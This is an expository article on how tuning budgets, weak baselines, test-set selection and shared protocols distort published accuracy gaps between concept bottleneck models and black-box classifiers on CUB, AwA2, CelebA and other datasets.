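Suppose accuracy varies between settings around an average μ with a standard deviation σ. If the results are independent and normally distributed, the best of n settings has an expected accuracy of

$$\mu + \sigma E_n, \qquad E_n = n \int z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable.

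| Settings tried | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lead of the best over the average, in standard deviations | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Suppose a black box and a bottleneck model both average 80% accuracy across hyperparameter settings, with a standard deviation of one point. A team that tries 4 settings for the black box and 16 for the bottleneck model can expect best scores of 81.0% and 81.8%. The bottleneck model then appears 0.7 points better (before rounding), although the two are equally good. The expected best score rises fastest over the first few trials, so the black box is at the greatest disadvantage when it was trained only once.

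Real searches don't meet the formula's assumptions. Neighbouring learning rates give similar results, so 16 settings act like fewer than 16 independent ones. Accuracy also has a ceiling, so good settings differ little, while bad ones can fail badly. This keeps the best result closer to the average than the formula predicts.

Published results allow a rough check of the formula. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports CUB accuracy for eight settings of a bottleneck model whose concept scores are meant to draw on the right part of the image. The eight results average 74.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The formula predicts that the best of eight will be 0.8 points above the average, and the actual best was 0.7 points above.

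Part of this advantage is real, because better settings produce a better network. For that part, the comparison is unfair only because the other network wasn't tuned as hard. The rest is luck on the validation images, which doesn't carry over to new ones. If real differences between settings and luck each have a standard deviation of one point, the best of 16 settings will score 2.5 points above average on the validation images but only about 1.2 points above average on new ones.

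### The 2020 study

Koh and colleagues gave every bird model the same basic hyperparameter search, covering 16 combinations of two learning rates, four schedules for lowering the rate and two strengths of regularisation. All the models trained on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured photographs. The architectures and many settings came from earlier high-performing systems, which had presumably been tuned without a bottleneck.

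The search for the joint and multitask models also covered the weight on the concept loss. The paper doesn't report how many values were tried. If there were five, each combined with the full grid, those models had 80 trials to the standard model's 16, which would raise their expected best score by another 0.7 standard deviations.

The joint model had extra search that the standard model did not, so the 2.4-point gap between them is, if anything, too small. The joint model's 3.7-point gap with the multitask model is more reliable because both had the extra search. The least reliable figure is the multitask model's 1.3-point lead over the standard model, which measures the value of concept labels. With a standard deviation of one point between settings, the additional trials alone could account for about half of that lead.

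The sequential model had a different disadvantage, because Koh and colleagues chose its concept predictor's settings by concept accuracy but chose the other models' settings by task accuracy. The settings that best predict 112 attributes may not be the ones that best separate 200 species, so some of the sequential model's 6.8-point gap may come from tuning its concept predictor for concept accuracy.

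The hyperparameter search was smaller for the knee models. The researchers took most settings from an earlier study and tuned the learning rate and its schedule. Their grid lists three starting learning rates, but two are identical, presumably because of a misprint.

### Released checkpoints as baselines

Yuksekgonul and colleagues did no hyperparameter search for the downloaded bird classifier they used as a black box. For the rival joint bottleneck model, they tried four learning rates, four concept weights and four regularisation strengths. The grid as printed has 64 combinations, but only 48 are distinct because one learning rate is listed twice.

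The best of 48 independent settings is expected to be 2.2 standard deviations above the average, so a standard deviation of 0.8 points between settings would be enough to produce the joint model's 1.7-point lead. This assumes that the downloaded network performs like an average setting, but its maintainer may have tuned it carefully.

On skin lesions, a downloaded checkpoint could have the opposite effect. Another team had trained the network on the HAM10000 dataset. Yuksekgonul and colleagues then made their own split of the dataset, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Unless the two teams' splits match, the network had already been trained on some of the test images. That would inflate the black box's area under the ROC curve of 0.963, and probably also the post-hoc model's 0.947, because that model uses the same network's features. The gap of 0.016 is hard to interpret without knowing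 how the splits overlap.

### A ResNet-50 without augmentation

Jeon and colleagues report 78.25% accuracy on CUB for a black-box ResNet-50. They trained it for 90 epochs on images 224 pixels wide, using one fixed recipe from a 2017 paper. They did not use data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and recolouring), which usually helps when there are only about 30 photographs per species because it gives the network more varied examples.

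*EnGraf-Net* (2025), a paper on fine-grained image classification, lists a plain ResNet-50 at 84.5% on the same dataset. *Multi-scale Activation, Refinement, and Aggregation* (2025) lists ten specialised methods built on a ResNet-50 at 87.5% to 90.5%, but these add components designed to tell similar classes apart, so the plain network is the better comparison.

| Bottleneck model in the 2025 comparison | CUB accuracy | Gap with the 78.25% black box | Gap with a ResNet-50 at 84.5% |
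|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | 73.2% | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| VLG-CBM | 76.5% | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| Locality-aware | 75.2% | 3.0 | 9.3 |

The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost to the bottleneck. Papers on fine-grained recognition often use images 448 pixels wide, so some of the 6.3-point gap between the two black boxes may come from resolution instead of tuning. The bottleneck models would probably improve under a better recipe too. Jeon and colleagues name augmentation as future work, which suggests that they also trained their own model without it. If so, the 3.0-point gap could be a fair estimate of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck under a weak recipe, but it would still be a poor guide for somebody choosing between this model and the best ResNet-50 they could train.

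The researchers also tuned the two models differently. For their own model, they compared patch sizes and other settings, mainly by accuracy but also by the quality of the explanations. They picked a setting 0.15 points below the most accurate of the eight in their table, so the selection did little to inflate the model's accuracy. For the black box on Stanford Cars and on skin disease, they chose the AdamW optimiser because it gave better validation accuracy than the alternative. On CUB they kept the older recipe's optimiser for the black box but used AdamW for their own model. Running the black box with AdamW and augmentation would be an easy way to find out how much of the 78.25% is due to the recipe.

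### Equal budgets

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), a paper on correcting concepts when test images differ from the training images, gives all its baselines "the same capacity and budget for finetuning and training" where possible. The baselines include an ordinary network as the black box, and results are averaged over three seeds. The plain bottleneck model is trained jointly and passes probabilities to the final layer. The incomplete versions of the datasets keep a random quarter of CUB's concepts and a tenth of those in AwA2, a set of animal photographs.

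| Dataset | Black box | Joint bottleneck | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 71.2% | 71.0% | 0.2 |
| CUB, incomplete concepts | 71.4% | 56.5% | 15.0 |
| AwA2 | 89.2% | 87.5% | 1.7 |
| AwA2, incomplete concepts | 89.3% | 76.3% | 13.1 |

An equal tuning budget doesn't guarantee a strong baseline. This black box is 11 points less accurate on CUB than the standard model of 2020, and a gap of 0.2 points between two weak networks may not hold for stronger ones. The researchers also chose the bottleneck model's settings by its accuracy throughout the process of correcting concepts, which may have lowered its accuracy before corrections in exchange for higher accuracy after them. The black box has no concepts to correct, so its settings were presumably chosen by plain accuracy.

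Readers can't tell from "when possible" how many trials each model had. *D2ML* (2026), a paper on screening small molecules for drug discovery, documents its tuning budget better. It gave each neural model and each linear baseline 40 trials, and it lists the ranges searched. It also reports that an automatic rule stopped 26 to 35 of the 40 trials early for each neural model. Equal counts can still favour a linear model, because it has fewer settings and 40 trials explore them more thoroughly.

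### A 41-point lead that shrank

Lafrance (2026), in *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities*, is unusually frank about a result that depended on a weak baseline. The study compares a pipeline built on a tabular foundation model with ordinary classifiers on the same frozen features. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained to classify rows of numbers without retraining for each dataset.

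In an earlier version, the pipeline beat an untuned linear classifier by about 41 points on three audio datasets, which seemed to form a special group. Lafrance writes that this group "disappears entirely" when the baselines include well-tuned ones. The appendix has the details:

| Audio dataset and features | Lead over untuned linear classifier | Lead over best tuned baseline | Best tuned baseline |
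|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanSound8K, MFCC | about 46 | 7.3 | XGBoost |
| ESC-50, MFCC | about 41 | 18.7 | XGBoost |
| ESC-50, mel statistics | about 36 | 18.0 | Logistic regression |

The average lead fell from 41 points to 14.7, so over a third of it remained. These datasets no longer form a separate group, because they now belong with two others that show moderate gains.

In the first two rows, the type of model changes as well as the tuning, because the best baseline is XGBoost rather than a linear classifier. Both baselines are linear only in the third row, where tuning seems to account for about 18 points.

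Post-hoc and label-free bottleneck models usually have a linear baseline too, so their comparisons may share the problem shown in the third row. That row is probably an extreme case, because these audio features are simple statistics of the sound, whereas image encoders produce features that linear classifiers handle well.

### Seeds, spread and the test set

The figure after ± means different things in these papers. Koh and colleagues report two standard deviations, so single runs of their joint bird model typically vary by 0.3 points. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report standard errors over ten seeds. Their post-hoc bird model has ±0.8, and if that is a true standard error, single runs vary by 0.8 times the square root of ten, or 2.5 points, which is as large as the model's gap with the black box. Their black boxes have no ±, and neither does the 78.25% ResNet-50, so readers can't tell whether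 a baseline's accuracy came from a single lucky run.

Some researchers also choose settings on the test images. CUB has no official validation set, and *Beyond Frequency* (2025), another paper on fine-grained classification, labels its 5,794 official test photographs "Valid". Jeon and colleagues chose settings and stopping points by "validation accuracy", but they describe only two sets of images per dataset and count all 5,994 official training photographs as training data, so their validation set is probably the test set. *OPAL* (2026) avoids this by setting aside a fifth of the training images when a dataset has no validation set.

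Tuning hyperparameters on the test set usually inflates accuracy only slightly. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) trained 36,000 models and compared the best of 30 settings chosen on validation data with the best chosen on test data. Choosing on the test set added 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and roughly 0.7 to 1.6 points on smaller tasks, mostly less than the variation between runs. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, the same setting scored best on both the validation and test images.

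In experiments by Fregonara and colleagues, the order of the models hardly changed when every model was tuned on the test set. But if only one model is tuned that way and the other is tuned on validation data, the comparison favours the first. The experiments used random search with 30 trials, and Fregonara and colleagues note that a person who repeatedly adjusts a model after seeing its test score could gain more. This is a reason to distrust accuracy gaps of a percentage point or less between a bottleneck model and a black box when only one of them had its settings chosen on the test images.

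### Gaps too large for tuning to explain

Tuning moves accuracy by a few points, so it can't explain the far larger gaps in some published comparisons if the baseline was trained competently. Its effect can be roughly bounded. For a linear probe on a good image encoder, repeated measurements by different teams usually agree within 0.3 points and differ by about one point at worst. For a fine-tuned network, going from one trial to 64 adds 2.3 points if accuracy varies by one point across settings, and a poor training recipe can lower accuracy by more than that. The 6.3-point gap between the two ResNet-50s, which may include an effect of image size, is a generous upper limit.

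| Comparison | Gap | Could tuning explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free on CUB, five concepts per species | 23.2 | No |
| Post-hoc on CIFAR-100, 170 labelled concepts | 18.1 | No |
| Joint on CUB, a quarter of the concepts | 15.0 | No |
| Post-hoc on CIFAR-10, 170 labelled concepts | 11.1 | No |
| Sequential against multitask on CUB, 2020 | 8.1 | Unlikely |
| Locality-aware on CUB | 3.0 | Possibly |
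| Post-hoc on CUB | 2.4 | Possibly |
| Joint on CUB with a frozen backbone | −1.7 | Probably |

The direction of the tuning bias matters as well as its size. A negative gap, where the bottleneck model beats the black box, is least convincing when the bottleneck model had the larger hyperparameter search, as with the joint model on a frozen backbone.

Most of the accuracy gaps that would clearly remain after equal tuning come from bottlenecks with too few concepts for the task or a strict limit on how many each class may use. Hardly anyone disputes that such models lose accuracy. Careful tuning is needed to support claims that a bottleneck with a good concept list loses almost no accuracy or beats the black box, since these claims usually rest on differences of less than three points.

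## Studies that run many methods under one protocol

An accuracy figure copied from another paper depends on the backbone, training recipe and tuning used there. Researchers can control for these factors by retraining every method under shared settings. Several teams did so between 2022 and 2026, and the accuracy gaps they found often differ from those in the original papers. Shared settings can also be unfair, because they may suit one method better than another.

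### Concept embeddings on a shared ResNet-34

An ordinary bottleneck passes one number per concept to the final layer. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced that number with a vector, or embedding, of 16 numbers. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent". It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

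$$\hat{c} = p\,c^{+} + (1-p)\,c^{-}$$

If the model gives "hooked beak" a probability of 0.1 and a user corrects it to 1, the final layer receives c⁺ instead of a mixture of 10% c⁺ and 90% c⁻.

With 112 concepts, the final layer receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112. Both vectors also depend on the image, so two birds that certainly have black wings can have different "black wings" vectors and get different answers. The model's answer therefore depends on more than the concept predictions, so it is not a concept bottleneck model in the strict sense.

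The researchers started every image model from the same pretrained ResNet-34 and used the same concept weight, learning rate and stopping rule, with five seeds. Their black box is as wide as the embedding model but trains without concept labels. Besides CUB, they used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They chose eight yes-or-no facial attributes, made each of the 256 combinations a class, and gave the models only six of the attributes as concepts. XOR is a synthetic task in which the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. Gaps with the black box are in brackets.

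| Model | CUB | CelebA | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 73.4% | 26.8% | 99.3% |
| Joint, yes-or-no concepts | 67.1% (6.3) | 24.2% (2.6) | 51.3% (48.0) |
| Joint, probabilities | 73.0% (0.4) | 25.1% (1.7) | 51.4% (47.9) |
| Hybrid with unnamed units | 70.7% (2.7) | 30.2% (−3.4) | 99.2% (0.1) |
| Concept embeddings | 77.1% (−3.7) | 30.6% (−3.8) | 99.2% (0.2) |

The 48-point gaps on XOR come from the linear final layer, not from missing concepts, since the two concepts determine the answer. To compute XOR, a linear layer with weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b would need b < 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0. Adding the middle two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b > 0, which contradicts the last. A small hidden layer between the concepts and the answer could solve the task.

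On CelebA, concept embeddings beat the black box by 3.8 points (5% in the paper's text). The hybrid, which has the same labels and width as the embedding model, beats the black box by 3.4 points even though its extra units aren't tied to concepts. So about nine-tenths of the embedding model's lead probably comes from training on concept labels. These labels add no information about an image beyond its class label, because each class is a combination of the attributes, but the network can learn from them how the 256 classes are related.

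The lead on CUB is less convincing because the black box is weak. Its accuracy of 73.4% is 9.1 points below that of the standard model of 2020, while the joint model with probabilities is only 4.6 points below its 2020 counterpart. The new backbone and recipe evidently lowered the black box's accuracy about twice as much as the joint model's, which shrank the gap between them from 4.9 points to 0.4.

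The hybrid's result on CUB is also unreliable. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 64.3% to 77.7%, and with only 28 of the 112 concepts it reached 77.2%, slightly above the embedding model's 76.8%. Removing concepts is unlikely to improve accuracy, so one or two bad runs may have lowered the hybrid's average with all 112.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues checked that the methods ranked in the same order with a ResNet-18. This is useful evidence, but the two networks belong to one family. The researchers also kept all other settings fixed, so they didn't test whether a different learning rate or concept weight would have helped one method more than another.

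### Five models with one list of concepts

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) retrained three methods that take their concept labels from vision-language models: LaBo, the label-free model and VLG-CBM. They added a bottleneck model with human labels and a simple one with labels from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Every method used the dataset's own concepts instead of a list from a language model. Their main conclusion was that accuracy and concept quality are not strongly related, and the journal version (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) keeps it.

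The tasks were to identify birds in CUB, predict the recorded gender of celebrities in CelebA from 39 other attributes, and spot a red pill in Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes. The study measured answers by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and concepts by the area under the ROC curve, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores are averages over five runs, with the answer score first and the concept score second.

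| Source of concept labels | CUB | CelebA | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.69 / 0.91 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| LLaVA | 0.66 / 0.43 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, in LaBo | 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.76 / 0.31 |
| CLIP, in the label-free model | 0.68 / 0.25 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.96 / 0.31 |
| Grounding DINO, in VLG-CBM | 0.60 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.52 / 0.24 |

On CUB, the label-free model identifies birds almost as well as the model with human labels, but its concepts are far worse. On CelebA, the model with the best concepts is tied for the lowest answer score. A small accuracy gap is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are right, even when people chose the concept list.

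The concept scores are odd. Random guessing gives 0.5 on the ordinary area under the ROC curve, so a score of 0.25 would mean the model is systematically wrong. The researchers may have rescaled the measure or calculated it differently, so I would trust the order of the scores more than their values.

LaBo has the highest published accuracy on CUB at 81.9%, followed by VLG-CBM at 75.8% and the label-free model at 74.3%. This study found the reverse order. Debole and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to the shorter concept list, since the original models used hundreds or thousands of concepts and here they had 112. This is plausible, because meaningless concepts also become more useful in large numbers.

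They attribute LaBo's score of 0.27 to its backbone, because LaBo used CLIP while the other four models used a ResNet-18 already trained on CUB. But the backbone can't be the whole reason, since Yang and colleagues got 71.8% from LaBo with a small CLIP encoder that also had no special training on these birds. LaBo normally uses 50 phrases written for each species, and its weights are all positive. With 112 shared attributes, it can't count a white belly as evidence against a crow. The shared list therefore probably hurts LaBo more than methods that allow negative weights.

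The study controls which concepts the methods use more strictly than which features they use. On CelebA and Shapes3D, the models with labels from humans or LLaVA used a partly fine-tuned ResNet-18, while the others used frozen CLIP encoders. This difference could explain why the models with human labels had a lower answer score on CelebA. The LLaVA prompt also included the correct class before each concept question, so LLaVA could answer from learned associations with the bird species and make little use of the image.

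The results include no black-box model, so they show how the methods compare with one another but not how much accuracy each loses relative to a black box. The human-label model can't serve as that baseline because it also has a bottleneck, and its own accuracy gap is unknown.

### Frozen features and a small black box

*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) does include a black box, and it controls the features more tightly. The researchers implemented all the concept models in one software library, ran each image once through a frozen encoder, and trained every model on the stored features. The encoder was DINOv2 for CUB and for AwA2, a set of animal photographs.

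The study's own method gives the model several formulas for computing the answer from the concepts. A small neural network, the selector, uses the image features to pick one. With a single linear formula, the method is an ordinary bottleneck model. The comparison also includes concept embeddings and two methods based on logical rules. DCR generates a new rule for each image, and CMR selects from a fixed set of learned rules.

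The researchers trained every concept model's answer predictor on true concepts and rounded yes-or-no concept predictions to 0 or 1. The incomplete versions of the datasets keep seven groups of bird attributes and nine animal attributes. Accuracies are averages over five seeds.

| Model | CUB | CUB, incomplete | AwA2 | AwA2, incomplete | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 81.7% | 81.3% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 87.6% |
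| Concept embeddings | 81.8% | 77.7% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 87.7% |
| One linear formula | 68.6% | 54.6% | 97.6% | 74.2% | 81.5% |
| Two linear formulas | 70.0% | 68.4% | 97.6% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| DCR | 19.8% | 61.5% | 26.0% | 96.6% | 17.2% |
| CMR, two rules | 0.5% | 61.0% | 96.4% | 96.5% | 9.8% |

The ordinary bottleneck model's gap is 13.1 points on CUB and zero on AwA2. With incomplete concepts, it grows to 26.7 and 23.4 points.

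The black box is a network with one hidden layer, and on CUB it is probably not the strongest that these features allow. Its accuracy of 81.7% is below the 82.5% of the fine-tuned standard model of 2020 and the 84.5% that Yang and colleagues got from a linear probe on a larger CLIP encoder. The hidden layer has 64 units by default, though the researchers adjusted this for each dataset. If they kept 64 units for CUB, the network had to compress 768 features into 64 to tell 200 species apart, and it could be less accurate than a linear probe on the same features. Adding that probe to the table would take minutes and show whether this is so. If the probe were more accurate, the gap between each concept model and the black box on CUB would grow by the same amount, so the order of the concept models wouldn't change.

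On AwA2 with its full concept list, the black box, concept embeddings and the ordinary bottleneck all reach 97.6% accuracy. The task is too easy to show a difference between them, so the weakness of the baseline hardly matters here.

DINOv2 stays frozen for both models in this study, so the comparison is fair for a team that won't fine-tune it either. Fine-tuning might not help both models equally, because the concept predictor has to detect 112 attributes while the black box only has to separate the species. In 2020, with fine-tuning, the gap between the independent and standard models was 6.5 points, about half of the 13.1 here. But the 2020 model also passed probabilities to its answer predictor, while this one passes only yes or no, so the larger gap may come from the rounding as much as from the frozen features.

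The jump from one formula to two also needs care. On AwA2 with nine attributes, it raises accuracy from 74.2% to 97.3%. The selector sees the image features, and its choice between M formulas can carry up to

$$\log_2 M \text{ bits}$$

of information that no concept describes. One bit is enough to separate two animals with identical attributes, if the selector learns to send them to different formulas. Users can read both formulas in full, which is a real benefit, but they can't see why the model chose one of them. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The 0.3-point gap that remains is therefore the gap of nine concepts plus a hidden switch.

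### A benchmark with known concepts

Researchers rarely know which concepts determine the correct answer for a photograph. Skirzyński and colleagues built synthetic tasks in which those concepts are known. In one, a model sorts pictures of robots into two fictional types, and a known rule relates the type to body parts such as knees and feet. The training pictures contain six kinds of foot, and the test pictures contain ten.

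The team trained four concept models and an end-to-end network over ten seeds. Besides an ordinary bottleneck and concept embeddings, they used ProbCBM, which represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors, and ECBM, which learns concepts and answers from one shared encoding of the image. The end-to-end network got about 88%. These are the gaps with it before anyone corrects a concept, in percentage points:

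| Concepts | Ordinary bottleneck | Concept embeddings | ProbCBM | ECBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 3.5 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Listed from the training pictures | 10.4 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 14.0 |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 16.1 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Written by a language model | 15.3 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

ECBM has the smallest gap in the first row and the largest in the second, although the code and robots are the same in both. A study that used only one concept list could therefore have ranked it first or last. The researchers traced its poor result in the second row to the training loss. When they removed the part of the loss that makes ECBM learn the incomplete concepts, its accuracy rose by 8 points.

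In the last two rows, the "ordinary bottleneck" is the label-free model. Its gaps of 15 to 16 points are much larger than the 2.4 to 5.0 points in the original paper. Synthetic robots may be hard for CLIP to label, so the larger gaps don't contradict the results on photographs. They do show how much the method depends on CLIP's labels.

When the ordinary model uses the concepts of the true rule and a person corrects all of them, its accuracy rises to 92.0%, about 4 points above the black box. If it uses the concept list from the training pictures instead, it stays about 2 points below the black box even after correction, because 40% of the test robots have a kind of foot that the list doesn't cover.

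With automatic concepts, corrections made nearly every model worse. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each of the model's concept scores to yes or no. This changed none of the model's answers about the concepts, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had been using the exact values of the scores, which is leakage.

The bottleneck model did much better than the end-to-end network on the study's other task, deciding whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. A model could pass uncertain boards to a person, but had to be right on 99% of those it kept. The 27 concepts indicate whether each row, column and block is correct. With clear images, the ordinary bottleneck model handled 79.8% of the boards itself, compared with 2.6% for the end-to-end network.

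Here the concepts make up the whole rule, and there were only 1,000 boards, so the end-to-end network had to infer 27 conditions from a few hundred yes-or-no labels. The bottleneck model also had 27 concept labels per board. The study doesn't include a multitask baseline with the same labels, which would show how much of the lead comes from them. The researchers intend the benchmark for diagnosing models, not ranking them, and warn that its absolute results may be too optimistic for real data.

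### Direct replications

A replication repeats one paper's experiments instead of comparing many methods. Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, confirmed two of the post-hoc paper's claims, that the models preserve accuracy and that they don't need labelled concepts. They also tried the method on sound recordings, using a version of CLIP for audio:

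| Model | UrbanSound8K | ESC-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.3% | 67.0% |
| Post-hoc, concepts from text | 55.8% | 28.0% |
| Post-hoc, concepts from text, with a residual path | 60.3% | 28.0% |
| Post-hoc, concepts from examples | 41.1% | 40.0% |
| Post-hoc, concepts from examples, with a residual path | 46.2% | 41.0% |

The team concluded that the extension supports the main claim. That is reasonable for the text concepts on UrbanSound8K, where the gap is 5.5 points, or 1.0 with the residual path, but the same models lose 39 points on ESC-50. A model with a residual path can copy any linear classifier on the same features. If the original model is such a classifier, a loss that large suggests training went wrong.

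Editing the pure concept model raised its accuracy by 9.9 points in the original study, but in the replication its accuracy fell by 8.9 points when users chose the concepts to remove and by 8.1 when the team removed concepts at random. The replicators mention missing details and code, so their procedure may differ from the original.

*Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (Byrman et al., 2025) examined DN-CBM, which learns its concepts without labels and names them afterwards. Many of the names didn't match what the units responded to. A better naming method made the concepts easier to interpret in a user study but slightly lowered accuracy. The closest thing here to a replication of the label-free model is the rerun by Debole and colleagues.

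### Which gaps shrink, grow or reverse

Several gaps change a great deal between the original papers and the later studies.

| Model | Earlier gap | Later gap | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint with probabilities, CUB | 4.9 | 0.4 | Weaker black box |
| Independent, CUB | 6.5 | 13.1 | Frozen encoder, concepts rounded to yes or no |
| Label-free concepts, CIFAR-10 | 2.4 | 6.1 | New encoder, concepts rounded to yes or no |
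| Concept embeddings, CUB | −3.7 | −0.1 | Stronger black box |
| Concept embeddings, CUB with few concepts | about −3 | 3.6 | Stronger black box, different concepts |

In the first row, the earlier gap comes from the 2020 study and the later one from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. The later gaps in the other rows come from De Santis and colleagues.

The change in results for concept embeddings matters most for the original claims. Between the two studies, the black box improved by 8.3 points on CUB and the embedding model by 4.7, which removed nearly all of the embedding model's lead. With few concepts, the embedding model fell behind. The results still support the narrower claim that concept embeddings can match a black box when the concept list is good. They also lose much less accuracy than an ordinary bottleneck when the list is poor, but they let information bypass the named concepts.

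### What a common protocol costs

Using the same settings for every method can put some methods at a disadvantage. LaBo is the clearest example. Its result on CUB fell from 81.9% to a score of 0.27 when it was tested without its larger encoder and tailored phrases. Someone who saw only the later table would conclude that LaBo doesn't work on birds.

The logical methods may have had a similar problem. CMR gets 0.5% on CUB, the same as guessing among 200 species. De Santis and colleagues explain that a rule of the form "A and B and C" fails if the model gets any one of the concepts wrong. The arithmetic supports them up to a point. If each of 112 concepts is right 96.6% of the time, as in the 2020 study, and the errors are independent, then all 112 are right for only

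$$0.966^{112} \approx 2\%$$

of photographs. They also found that both logical methods became less accurate as they added concepts.

But on AwA2, which has 85 concepts, CMR gets over 95% while DCR gets 26.0%. Rule length can't explain such different results on the same data. One of the shared choices, such as rounding the concepts or training the rules only on true ones, may have suited CMR on AwA2 and made it fail elsewhere. The paper's claim that algebraic formulas beat logical ones by up to 65 points depends on these collapsed runs.

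A shared recipe can also handicap the black box, as it seems to have done in the 2022 study. On CUB, all the concept models in that study used a concept weight of 5, more than four times the 2020 weight, which equals 1.12 when the losses are averaged. One value may not have suited every model.

Before comparing methods under a common protocol, it helps to run each one in its original setting and confirm its published accuracy. Researchers can then change the backbone, the concept list and the training scheme one at a time. If LaBo's accuracy stayed near 72% on a small CLIP encoder and fell sharply only with the 112 shared concepts, the concept list would be the cause. Giving every method the same number of tuning trials would also help, because researchers could then find settings that suit each one.
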